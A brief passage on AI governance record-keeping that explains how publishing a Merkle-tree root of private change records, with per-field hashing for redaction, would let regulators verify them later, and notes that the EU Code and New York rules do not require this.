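Hashes would make such arrangements easier to check. A company could publish the root of a Merkle tree of its change records on the day it made them, while keeping the records private. If a regulator asked for record 4 three years later, the company would hand it over with its short list of hashes, and the regulator could confirm that it was the original. The company could also hash each field separately, which would let it black out a model's name and still show the date and the old and new thresholds.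 Neither the EU Code's record-keeping rules nor the New York provisions on reports and redactions require a company to publish such a hash.
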